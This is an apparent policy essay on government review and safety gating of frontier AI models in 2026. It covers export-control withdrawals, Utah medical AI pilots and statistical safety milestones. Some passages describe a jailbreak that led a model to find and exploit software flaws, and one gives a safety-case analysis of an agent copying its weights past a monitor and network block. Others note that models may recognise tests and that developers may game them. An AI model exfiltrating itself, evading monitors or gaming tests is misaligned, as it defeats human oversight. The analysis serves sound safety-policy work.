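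Moonshot compared the result with a similar version it had trained without these precautions. On its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the ordinary version scored 90.5% and the filtered one 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model had scored 33%. Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement.

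The effect is measurable, and few companies have published a comparison like this. But the filtering would hardly slow down an attacker. If attempts were independent, someone using the filtered model would succeed at least once in two tries 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary version.

The small effect has two likely causes. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more training, so it may have kept much of Kimi K3's hacking ability. Second, good programmers already have much of the skill hacking requires, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on one test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

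Government tests show how quickly the Kimi models improved. In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It also failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit tasks, which the best models did in about half. K3.1 Pro came out three months later, with the cyber data removed, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new and better-defended networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

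K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, so about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, anyone could download a model with roughly the same hacking ability. Moonshot can fairly say it kept its promise, because stronger closed models already existed. But the limit it promised to keep rises whenever an American company releases something better. If Moonshot sticks to that limit, a delay in the United States might also delay Chinese open-weight models, which people who call gates pointless usually overlook.

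### Are four months worth anything?

If the invented model's $20 billion of damage would be spread evenly over two years, and an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months, refusing to release the first model prevents only four months of damage, or about $3.3 billion. The expected benefit of the gate then drops from $200 million to $33 million, far below its $169 million cost. Under these assumptions, the delay has little value, and the country also gives up a useful product.

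AISI describes the same gap as "preparation time" for defenders. If they use the four months to fix flaws, attackers will have fewer to exploit with the open-weight model when it arrives. The hypothetical gate would be justified only if these repairs prevented about 81% of the damage in the remaining 20 months. Only repairs that wouldn't have happened without the delay count towards that figure, and many of them require defenders to have early access to the model.

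Whether they could manage it depends on what needs fixing. A large software company can repair its own website in days, while a hospital may keep a vulnerable scanner for a decade. At the end of October, after a run of serious flaws had come to light, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that more people and money were going into patching, but that the number of known flaws would take a long time to level off. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to its first partners more than six months earlier.

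Repairs can also help attackers. The makers of Firefox, a web browser with public source code, publish a fix before most users receive it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks require only one click from the victim. Delaying an AI release is worth much more if software companies also shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it on people's computers.

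So a few months can be valuable in cybersecurity, but only if someone has planned how to use them. The same delay would probably help less against a biological weapon, because new vaccines and better ventilation take longer to put in place than a software update. It might still be worthwhile, since *L* would be so much larger. AISI warns that its hacking results don't measure the gap in other abilities, and the gap in biology could be longer or shorter.

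### Who can afford to wait

Suppose an approval test costs $5 million and takes 60 days. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the fee is 0.05% of a year's revenue. A start-up with $20 million in the bank that spends $2 million a month would use up $9 million, nearly half its money, before it could sell anything. Its larger rival could keep selling its previously approved model during the test.

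There is evidence that this happened with medicines. In 1990 the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA regulation after 1962 had severely reduced the research productivity of smaller American drug companies. Larger companies suffered less, and gained sales because they faced less competition. Small biotech companies still discover many new drugs, but often sell them to a big company before the most expensive trials.

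Approval requirements can also discourage companies from being the first to release a new type of product. Ariel Dora Stern's 2017 study of medical devices found that the first device of a new type waited about seven months longer for approval than later ones, and that smaller companies were less likely to be first. Some of that extra time is reasonable because regulators know less about a new kind of device, but competitors then benefit from what regulators learned without waiting as long.

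These findings apply only partly to frontier AI. Training a frontier model already costs far more than most start-ups can raise, so a gate that applied only to the most capable models would fall mainly on companies that could afford it. The threshold would have to rise as training got cheaper, or the gate would start to apply to small developers. The government could also pay for the tests and promise a decision by a fixed date.

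A small company that adapts someone else's open-weight model is a harder case, because it may have no way of testing the original properly. A rule requiring such tests would push it towards buying access from a large developer, which could be expensive. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro. If an approval rule kept V4-Pro off the American market, law-abiding companies would lose the cheaper option, but criminals could still download it.

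## How US review of AI models worked in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks and asked OpenAI to hold back a third model. It acted without a licensing law and published no test that any of the three had to pass.

### From "proven safe" to a voluntary review

The idea began in May as a proposal close to approval regulation. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett compared AI models to new drugs and promised "a clear roadmap to everybody about how this is going to go", Bloomberg reported. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was already planning to evaluate frontier models before release, and The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) named it as a possible reviewer.

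An early draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. In May, the White House dropped its plans to sign that version when President Trump worried that it would weaken American companies' lead over China. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the review to 30 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

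The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The government's access would come before the partners received the model, so the public might wait longer than 30 days.

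The order deals only with hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless the model was also good at breaking into computers. It also doesn't specify what happens if the government finds something alarming, so the developer could still release the model. Tech Policy Press objected that showing a model to the NSA first isn't a safety review and merely makes the model part of one country's intelligence apparatus. That description is fair, although early access could help the government warn hospitals and banks about flaws.

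The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to promote innovation, stronger cybersecurity and American leadership, rather than as a safety test for releases. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The order's wording is narrower than that. Nothing in its section on frontier models may be read as authorising a mandatory licence, but the government's powers under other laws are unaffected, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

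### What happened to CAISI

The order doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the commerce secretary only a consulting role, through the head of the standards institute that houses CAISI. When Axios asked why, a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer, and the White House described its AI policy as a "whole-of-government effort" (Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026)).

CAISI's limited capacity may have been one reason. If each tester costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, its $15 million budget would cover 50 people and leave nothing for computing power. The NSA is far larger and has its own hackers, but the order assigns it only hacking tests. CAISI still tested the safeguards on Anthropic's model in June and tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so it can examine a model within weeks. Officials haven't said how many of its staff took part, and a few tests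 don't show that it could review every frontier model.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable was available to everyone, while Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic did the same with the later 5.2 versions.

At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would switch both models off for everyone. It later explained that it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Developers found that automated jobs had stopped halfway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models,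 including cheaper Chinese ones (Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026)).

### Is using a chatbot an export?

Lutnick used export control law by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

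Lutnick cited two powers. One is a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either one fits. A customer in Paris who sends Fable a question gets an answer but not the model's weights. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The government's best reply is probably that a foreign lab could distill the model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the same rules let companies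 share object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

The legal case for applying the directive to ordinary customers was therefore weak. It was stronger for any foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights transfers the technology itself. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may not decide the question.

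### Three explanations of the danger

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg, in a story carried by News Times (2026), reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the need for restrictions. Both accounts can be right if his letter named the danger without giving facts to support it.

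Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an unnamed official gave Axios another reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Keeping out foreign spies requires checks on customers, while stopping a jailbreak requires a better filter. If the problem was the government's own computers, Anthropic could do little except wait.

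Accounts of what happened before the release also conflict. The official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. Perhaps different parts of the government gave different answers, but neither account names the officials involved.

### What the jailbreak showed

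Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Older and weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. At least eight models could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave criminals nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and the withdrawal was unnecessary.

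Amazon and the government could have contradicted this account, since both had the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. But a regulator could reasonably worry that a trick that worked on easy tasks might also work on hard ones with more effort. The Commerce Department could have tested this and published a summary.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked which technical evaluations lay behind the decision, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the public notice process in the 2018 law. They wanted answers by 26 June, but the department hasn't made any public.

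### What changed before the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos again. He had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for them, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The Commerce Department had also assessed "diversion risks", but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) found no detail on the release protocols that Anthropic had promised to work on with the government. Lutnick removed the remaining controls on 30 June (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)), and Fable returned the next day.

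The main technical change was a new classifier for dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

CAISI tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong, but CAISI hasn't published its own assessment. If Anthropic's account is correct, the Commerce Department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department's head had considered too weak for Fable to stay on the market.

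Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Steptoe, a law firm, describes such promises as conditions of Fable's return. The promises didn't make the June model safer, though they may improve later reviews.

A better filter would also do little about the danger described in Lutnick's letter in the case of Mythos, which had fewer safeguards. The list of approved users mattered more for that model, since it controlled who could access it.

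### A request to OpenAI

On the day that Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of to everyone, as it had planned. The company wrote that it was "starting with a limited preview" at the government's request, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI told the government who the partners were. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

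Very little about this decision is public. OpenAI described a request and cited no legal order. Neither OpenAI nor the government explained what danger officials saw in GPT-5.6, what evidence they had, or what changed in those 12 days. Officials may have finished a test, strengthened some government systems, or had no objections left.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse the review, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best product over a weekend. The Center for American Progress argues that this made the review "voluntary" in name only.

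### The unpublished framework

The government finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but didn't publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The framework should set out how the government protects a developer's secrets and which partners get early access. The hacking tests and the score at which a model becomes "covered" are classified, but the order didn't make the framework itself secret.

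A White House official defended the decision, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune (2026) reported.

There is a good argument for keeping some of the review process secret. Developers who knew the exact hacking tasks could train their models to do badly on them, and a published threshold might reveal to foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous. But the government could keep the tasks secret and still publish who decides, how long they have and how a developer can object.

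The White House had still not published its framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic things that outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covered and whether developers could share those models with foreign governments.

### Auditors by the end of December

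After a summer of hacking incidents, the administration turned to what Trump called "self-policing". On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord under which each company would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord left open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

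The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the work. It started in October with a 120-day time limit and told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it agreed the first deadlines with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

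| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Take on an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it plans, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check compliance |

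The auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to check. An auditor who starts in December could help the company write good standards, but would then be checking work it helped produce. The companies also choose their own auditors, there is no deadline for finishing an audit, and companies can release models without waiting for one.

Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators working inside their companies by November, so the deadline may change little for them, but it could matter more for the other four companies.

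### Was any of this a gate?

A developer needs to know all six parts of a gate to plan for it. The table compares the voluntary review, as set out in the June order, with the two interventions.

| Part | Voluntary review | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Models above a classified level of hacking ability | Two named models | One named model |
| Trigger | The developer comes forward | Apparently a jailbreak report | A government request |
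| Evidence required | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Judge | NSA director, who decides only whether a model is covered | Commerce secretary | Unknown officials |
| If nobody decides | The developer may go ahead | The models stay off | Unknown |
| How permission ends | Not stated | A letter, without notice | Not stated |

The government published no safety milestone for any of these. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's figure of 99% for blocking one technique, but Anthropic published it afterwards, and nobody has said that a lower figure would have failed.

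Developers also could not have known in advance how to pass. Anthropic spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the government, Britain's AISI and private testers, and apparently had official approval, yet the model was withdrawn three days after release. Anthropic had said publicly that some jailbreaks would be found. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model. The company is right about that standard, since AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested by the end of 2025.

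Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The jailbreak Amazon found would probably score low on the first measure. With a scale like this, officials could at least have explained why they thought the jailbreak was serious.

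### Speed, arbitrary power and the case for a statute

Supporters of government control can point out that the Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release, whereas California took 22 days to suspend Cruise after its car dragged a pedestrian. Anthropic then built a new safeguard in less than three weeks. So the common objection that government can't keep up with AI is too sweeping. But officials can act quickly more easily when they don't have to publish evidence or hear from the company first, and in this case they may have stopped a safe product. The department also couldn't have used the letter to recall an open-weight model.

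Opponents of licensing see this as arbitrary power. The administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Transformer called the result the worst version of a licensing regime and found it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company. The request to OpenAI two weeks later and the quick return of Fable suggest that dislike wasn't the only motive. But the government asked OpenAI to limit a launch, while it threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties. It hasn't explained the difference, so outsiders can't rule out retaliation.

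This is a strong argument against unlimited discretion, but not against a licensing law, since officials did all of this without one.

Anthropic and OpenAI asked the administration for a settled review process. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress, which thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, wants Congress to consider giving the government temporary power to restrict models. The government would have to disclose when it used the power, a court could review that use, and Congress might be able to overrule it.

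Of the three readings, the case for a statute fits the events best. A law such as the proposed MONITOR Act could have set in advance who would judge a model and by when, and required officials to give reasons that a court could check. Free-speech law might limit how far such a statute could go. Passing one also would not have settled how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, because that takes a good test and people with time to run it.

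## What safety milestones for AI could be

Even if a law names a judge and a deadline, someone still has to specify what a developer must show and what it may then do. Most of the pieces already exist in company policies, bills and pilot schemes. The table arranges them in five successive stages. Entries in italics are illustrations, and the rest come from existing practices or proposals.

| Stage | Permitted use | Evidence needed to enter | Judge | Stop rule | Monitoring |
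|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Work by the developer's own staff | Safety tests before use; *300 planted escape attempts, all caught* | Government evaluators inside the company | Pause after a severe alert unless staff show within 30 minutes that it was false | Automated monitor on every run that uses tools |
| Vetted testers | Defensive work by about 50 organisations | Misuse and behaviour tests by outsiders with full access to the model | *An evaluator the government assigns* | *One confirmed theft or attack ends access within a day* | Named users and a record of what they do |
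| Restricted customers | Listed jobs, with limits on tools, money or places | *Serious errors in that job below a rate fixed beforehand* | The regulator for that job | Return to closer review if results worsen | A person checks every case, then a sample |
| General access | Anyone, through the developer's servers | *100 hours of expert attack without a universal jailbreak* | A licensing body that relies on independent testers | *A universal jailbreak that the developer can't block within three days* | Automated filters and incident reports |
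| Downloadable weights | Anyone, on any computer, with any changes | Safeguards that survive retraining, *or no dangerous ability without them* | *The licensing body* | None that works after release | *Searches of public sites for altered copies* |

OpenAI already uses the monitoring and the 30-minute rule in the first row, and the draft SAFE AI Act would provide the evaluators. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners. The restricted stage follows the example of a medical pilot in Utah and California's limits on where driverless cars may go and how many a company may run. The MONITOR Act would create the licensing body.

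"Full access" needs a definition. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, they can also see some of its internal workings. At the highest, they can see all of them and retrain the model. The highest level might suit cases where the decision to deploy a model depends on the evaluators' results, as it always does when a model must pass a safety milestone before release.

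Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers of access: open models for learning, registered use for research and business, and recorded access to frontier models for vetted organisations. A model's tier depends mainly on what it can do, so a frontier model never becomes downloadable, however well it behaves. One of their reasons is that researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200, so a regulator can learn little about altered copies by testing the original. This is a strong argument for the last entry in the table's evidence column, which is that a developer should usually have to show, before releasing weights, that the model can't do the dangerous thing even with its safeguards removed.

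Testing a model before each stage of release delays public access. If the tests for vetted testers, restricted customers and general access took 30 days each, one after another, the public would wait three months. The best closed models lead open-weight ones by about four months, so the wait would take up most of that lead. Some of the work can overlap, since experts can attack the safeguards while the first customers are using the model. A model well behind the frontier could go straight to general access if it does no better on dangerous tasks than models already available to the public.

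### Three risks, three milestones

A milestone for misuse needs to measure both how much the model helps an attacker and how hard it is to get that help past the safeguards. If the help is small enough, the safeguards matter much less.

Suppose the milestone for help requires a trial to rule out that AI doubles novices' success rate. (This threshold is invented, like the others under this heading.) The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models would not have met it, because the plausible range ran as high as 2.62 times the success rate without AI. The researchers would have needed roughly 480 novices instead of 153 to lower the top of that range to 2 with the same central estimate. Few developers will delay a release for a trial in which 480 novices must learn to grow cells, so a regulator might have to accept a large trial of an older model plus quicker tests that compare it with the new one.

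Resistance is better measured in hours of expert work than by the percentage of requests refused, because an attacker needs only one method that works. The 100 hours in the table is about 14 times what Britain's AI Security Institute needed to break one model's biological safeguards in 2025. The rule should also specify which tools the experts may use. If an AI model can do much of the searching for them, 100 hours of work will be a far more serious attack next year than it is now.

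To guard against harmful conduct by the model itself, a developer should have to show that its monitor works as well as that the model passes behaviour tests, because the model may recognise those tests. Testers can plant harmful actions in ordinary work, such as a hidden change to a security setting, and count how many the monitor catches. If they plant 300 and the monitor catches them all, the rule of three puts its miss rate for actions of that kind below 1%, with 95% confidence. The miss rate for a capable model's own actions is probably higher, because the model may hide them better than the testers did. The test would still detect basic failures, such as a monitor that isn't switched on.

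The milestone for unreliability is an error rate in a specific job, and the natural comparison is with whoever does that job now. If the clerk in the payment example pays one forged invoice in 200, the assistant would need about 600 attempts without a mistake to show it is at least as good. That result would not show that the assistant is reliable at approving loans.

### Why one score would hide failures

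Suppose a regulator scores each model out of 100 for reliability, conduct and resistance to misuse, and requires an average of 75. A model that scores 98 for reliability, 97 for conduct and 30 for resistance to misuse would pass, while one that scores 74 on all three would fail, even though the second is much safer to release to the public. A developer just under the pass mark will also improve whichever score is easiest to raise, which is unlikely to be the one that worries the regulator.

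Toh and Jain avoid this by rating a system on four measures (capability, autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record) and applying the strictest tier that any of them indicates. They rate autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. A fairly weak model at level 4 could therefore face strict controls.

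Requiring a model to pass several separate milestones makes it more likely that a safe model will be held back. If each of three tests wrongly fails 5% of safe models, and the errors are independent, about 14% of safe models will fail at least one. This is a reason to make each test more accurate or allow a retest on fresh questions, rather than average the scores, which would only hide the problem.

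### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah authorised a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses photographs of the patient's face and their answers to medical questions. It can choose only from preapproved treatments that go on the skin, and it doesn't treat children or severe acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

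For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for a company, but only for the services in its proposal. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's outputs, and it may not imply that the state endorses the product.

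A safety milestone should depend on what doctors find in the first 100 patients, because even a bad system would reach the 100th. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* asks applicants to propose benchmarks for moving between phases and a procedure for moving back if results get worse. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. At 96%, a doctor would disagree about four times in the first 100 patients. The benchmarks have to separate serious mistakes, such as treating a skin cancer as acne, from differences of taste, such as choosing a slightly stronger cream than the doctor would have chosen.

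Suppose the doctors find no serious mistakes at all. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as

3/100 = 3%

after the first stage's 100 patients, and

3/500 = 0.6%

going by the second stage's 500 patients alone. If 20,000 people then used the service, 0.6% would be 120 serious mistakes. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 patients would probably not show up in the second stage at all, since there is a 95% chance that 500 patients include no case of it.

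This may be good enough for a skin cream, because the common harms are rashes, which heal, and patients can stop using the cream. The same numbers would be a poor basis for letting an AI start people on blood thinners. "No mistakes" also means only that a reviewing doctor saw nothing wrong with the decision, so the state would need to ask patients some weeks later whether their skin had improved.

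### What happened with repeat prescriptions

Utah had already tried a similar scheme with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions a doctor has already written. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for a doctor to check the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes the check as covering the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

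The AI can renew nearly 200 medications, so 250 patients spread evenly across them would be about one patient per drug. With 250 error-free renewals in a single class, the upper limit on the error rate for that class is 1.2%.

Dinsmore adds that doctors later review a random sample of about 10% of renewals. If the AI makes a serious mistake in one renewal in 1,000, it will on average issue 10,000 prescriptions, about ten of them with serious mistakes, before a reviewer sees one of those mistakes.

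About three months after the launch, a human clinician still had to authorise every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found possible weaknesses when people deliberately tried to trick the system. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases. Testing safety first makes sense, but the state can't decide whether a remaining risk is worth accepting until it knows what patients gain.

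The state also had trouble over who should judge. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late. Hooper Lundy, another law firm, reports that the state declined to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told board members it looked forward to involving them more. Nolla worked with the board before its own launch.

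Utah now wants to put some of this into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft from 24 November that sorts medical AI by how much it does before a clinician decides. A review counts as meaningful only if a licensed clinician has checked what the AI produced for that particular patient before the patient receives it. Nolla's checks on its first 100 patients appear to meet that definition, but its later checks would not, because the patient already has the prescription by then.

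A state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

### One failure in 10,000 runs

An AI agent can be tested in far more trials than a pilot study has patients. Suppose a developer wants to show that its agent deletes a customer's files by mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. By the rule of three, it needs about 30,000 runs without such a mistake. If each run takes an hour and costs $5, a thousand copies of the agent could finish in 30 hours for $150,000, which is cheap by the standards of frontier AI. If one run fails, the developer can't complete the 30,000 runs and dismiss the failure as an accident. A plan that allowed for one failure would need about 47,400 runs.

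Even a true rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. An agent that performs 50,000 tasks a day would delete somebody's files about five times a day.

The 30,000 runs must also be independent, and they seldom are. Nobody writes 30,000 different tasks by hand. Suppose the developer writes 300 and runs each one 100 times. Statisticians estimate how many independent runs this is worth by dividing the total by

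1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of runs per task and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task. With a correlation of just 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 30,000 runs are then worth about 2,750, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If the agent always does the same thing on the same task, the developer has really run only 300 trials, and the limit is 1 in 100.

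Testers can't estimate the correlation *r* from a test with no failures, because they need failures to compare. They have to assume a value or borrow one from an earlier, worse version of the agent. It's usually better to spend the money on more tasks than on more repetitions.

The figure is also less reliable when the agent faces attackers. If the agent handles 9,999 out of 10,000 kinds of file perfectly but always deletes the folder when it meets the other kind, an attacker who discovers that kind can send only those files and make the agent fail every time. An agent that reads files from strangers should therefore also have to pass an attack test.

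### Catastrophes too rare to count

Testers cannot run 30,000 trials of an AI agent escaping from a company and count how many end in disaster. If the acceptable rate were 1 in 10 million, the rule of three would require 30 million realistic trials without a disaster. A safety case therefore breaks the catastrophe into steps that testers can measure separately.

Suppose an agent can copy its own weights to an outside computer only if three things happen. It has to try, the monitor has to miss the attempt, and the block on outside connections has to fail. Tests suggest that the agent tries in fewer than 1 run in 1,000, that the monitor misses fewer than 1 attempt in 100, and that the block fails fewer than 1 time in 100. If the three are independent, the chance of all of them together is below

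1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

Clean results at each step would take about 3,000 + 300 + 300 = 3,600 trials instead of 30 million. (Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so confidence in all three together is only about 86%.)

The saving depends almost entirely on the defences failing independently. If a software fault that disables both the monitor and the block is present 1 time in 1,000, the chance that both fail together rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. The whole risk estimate is then about 11 times as high. A model clever enough to get past the block may also be able to avoid the monitor, which would make the failures even less independent.

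The Hugging Face break-in shows how a safety case could fail. A safety case for OpenAI's hacking tests that June would naturally have relied on the isolation of the agents and the company's automated monitors. The isolation failed, and nobody was running the monitors on those tests. The case could have been logical but based on the false premise that the monitors were running. A reviewer should therefore inspect the defences as well as the argument.

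A safety case can also omit a route to disaster because its writers didn't think of it. They usually work for the developer, which wants a good argument for release. One remedy is to pay a separate team to look for missing routes, and to publish its objections alongside the case. METR did something like this in its October review of Anthropic. It agreed that the risk was low but rejected much of the argument for that conclusion, and a regulator needs to know both.

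For these reasons, the 1 in 10 million figure is best used to find the weakest step. If the monitor's miss rate is 1 in 5, for example, the monitor clearly needs fixing.

### Making the tests hard to game

A developer that knows the test questions can train for them, so the examiner should keep some tests hidden. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked. Hidden tests are expensive because questions must be replaced once the developer has seen them, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers can read them as they arrive. If each realistic fraud scenario costs $500 to write, each new set of 300 costs $150,000. The developer also can't point out a faulty question that it has never seen. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a formal chance to correct factual errors. The examiner could provide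 that chance after the test by releasing the questions it is about to retire.

Who sets the exam matters as much as what is in it. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a faulty model. A developer that must accept whichever auditor it gets has a 20% chance of approval. If it can quietly consult all five and publish the best answer, its chance is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

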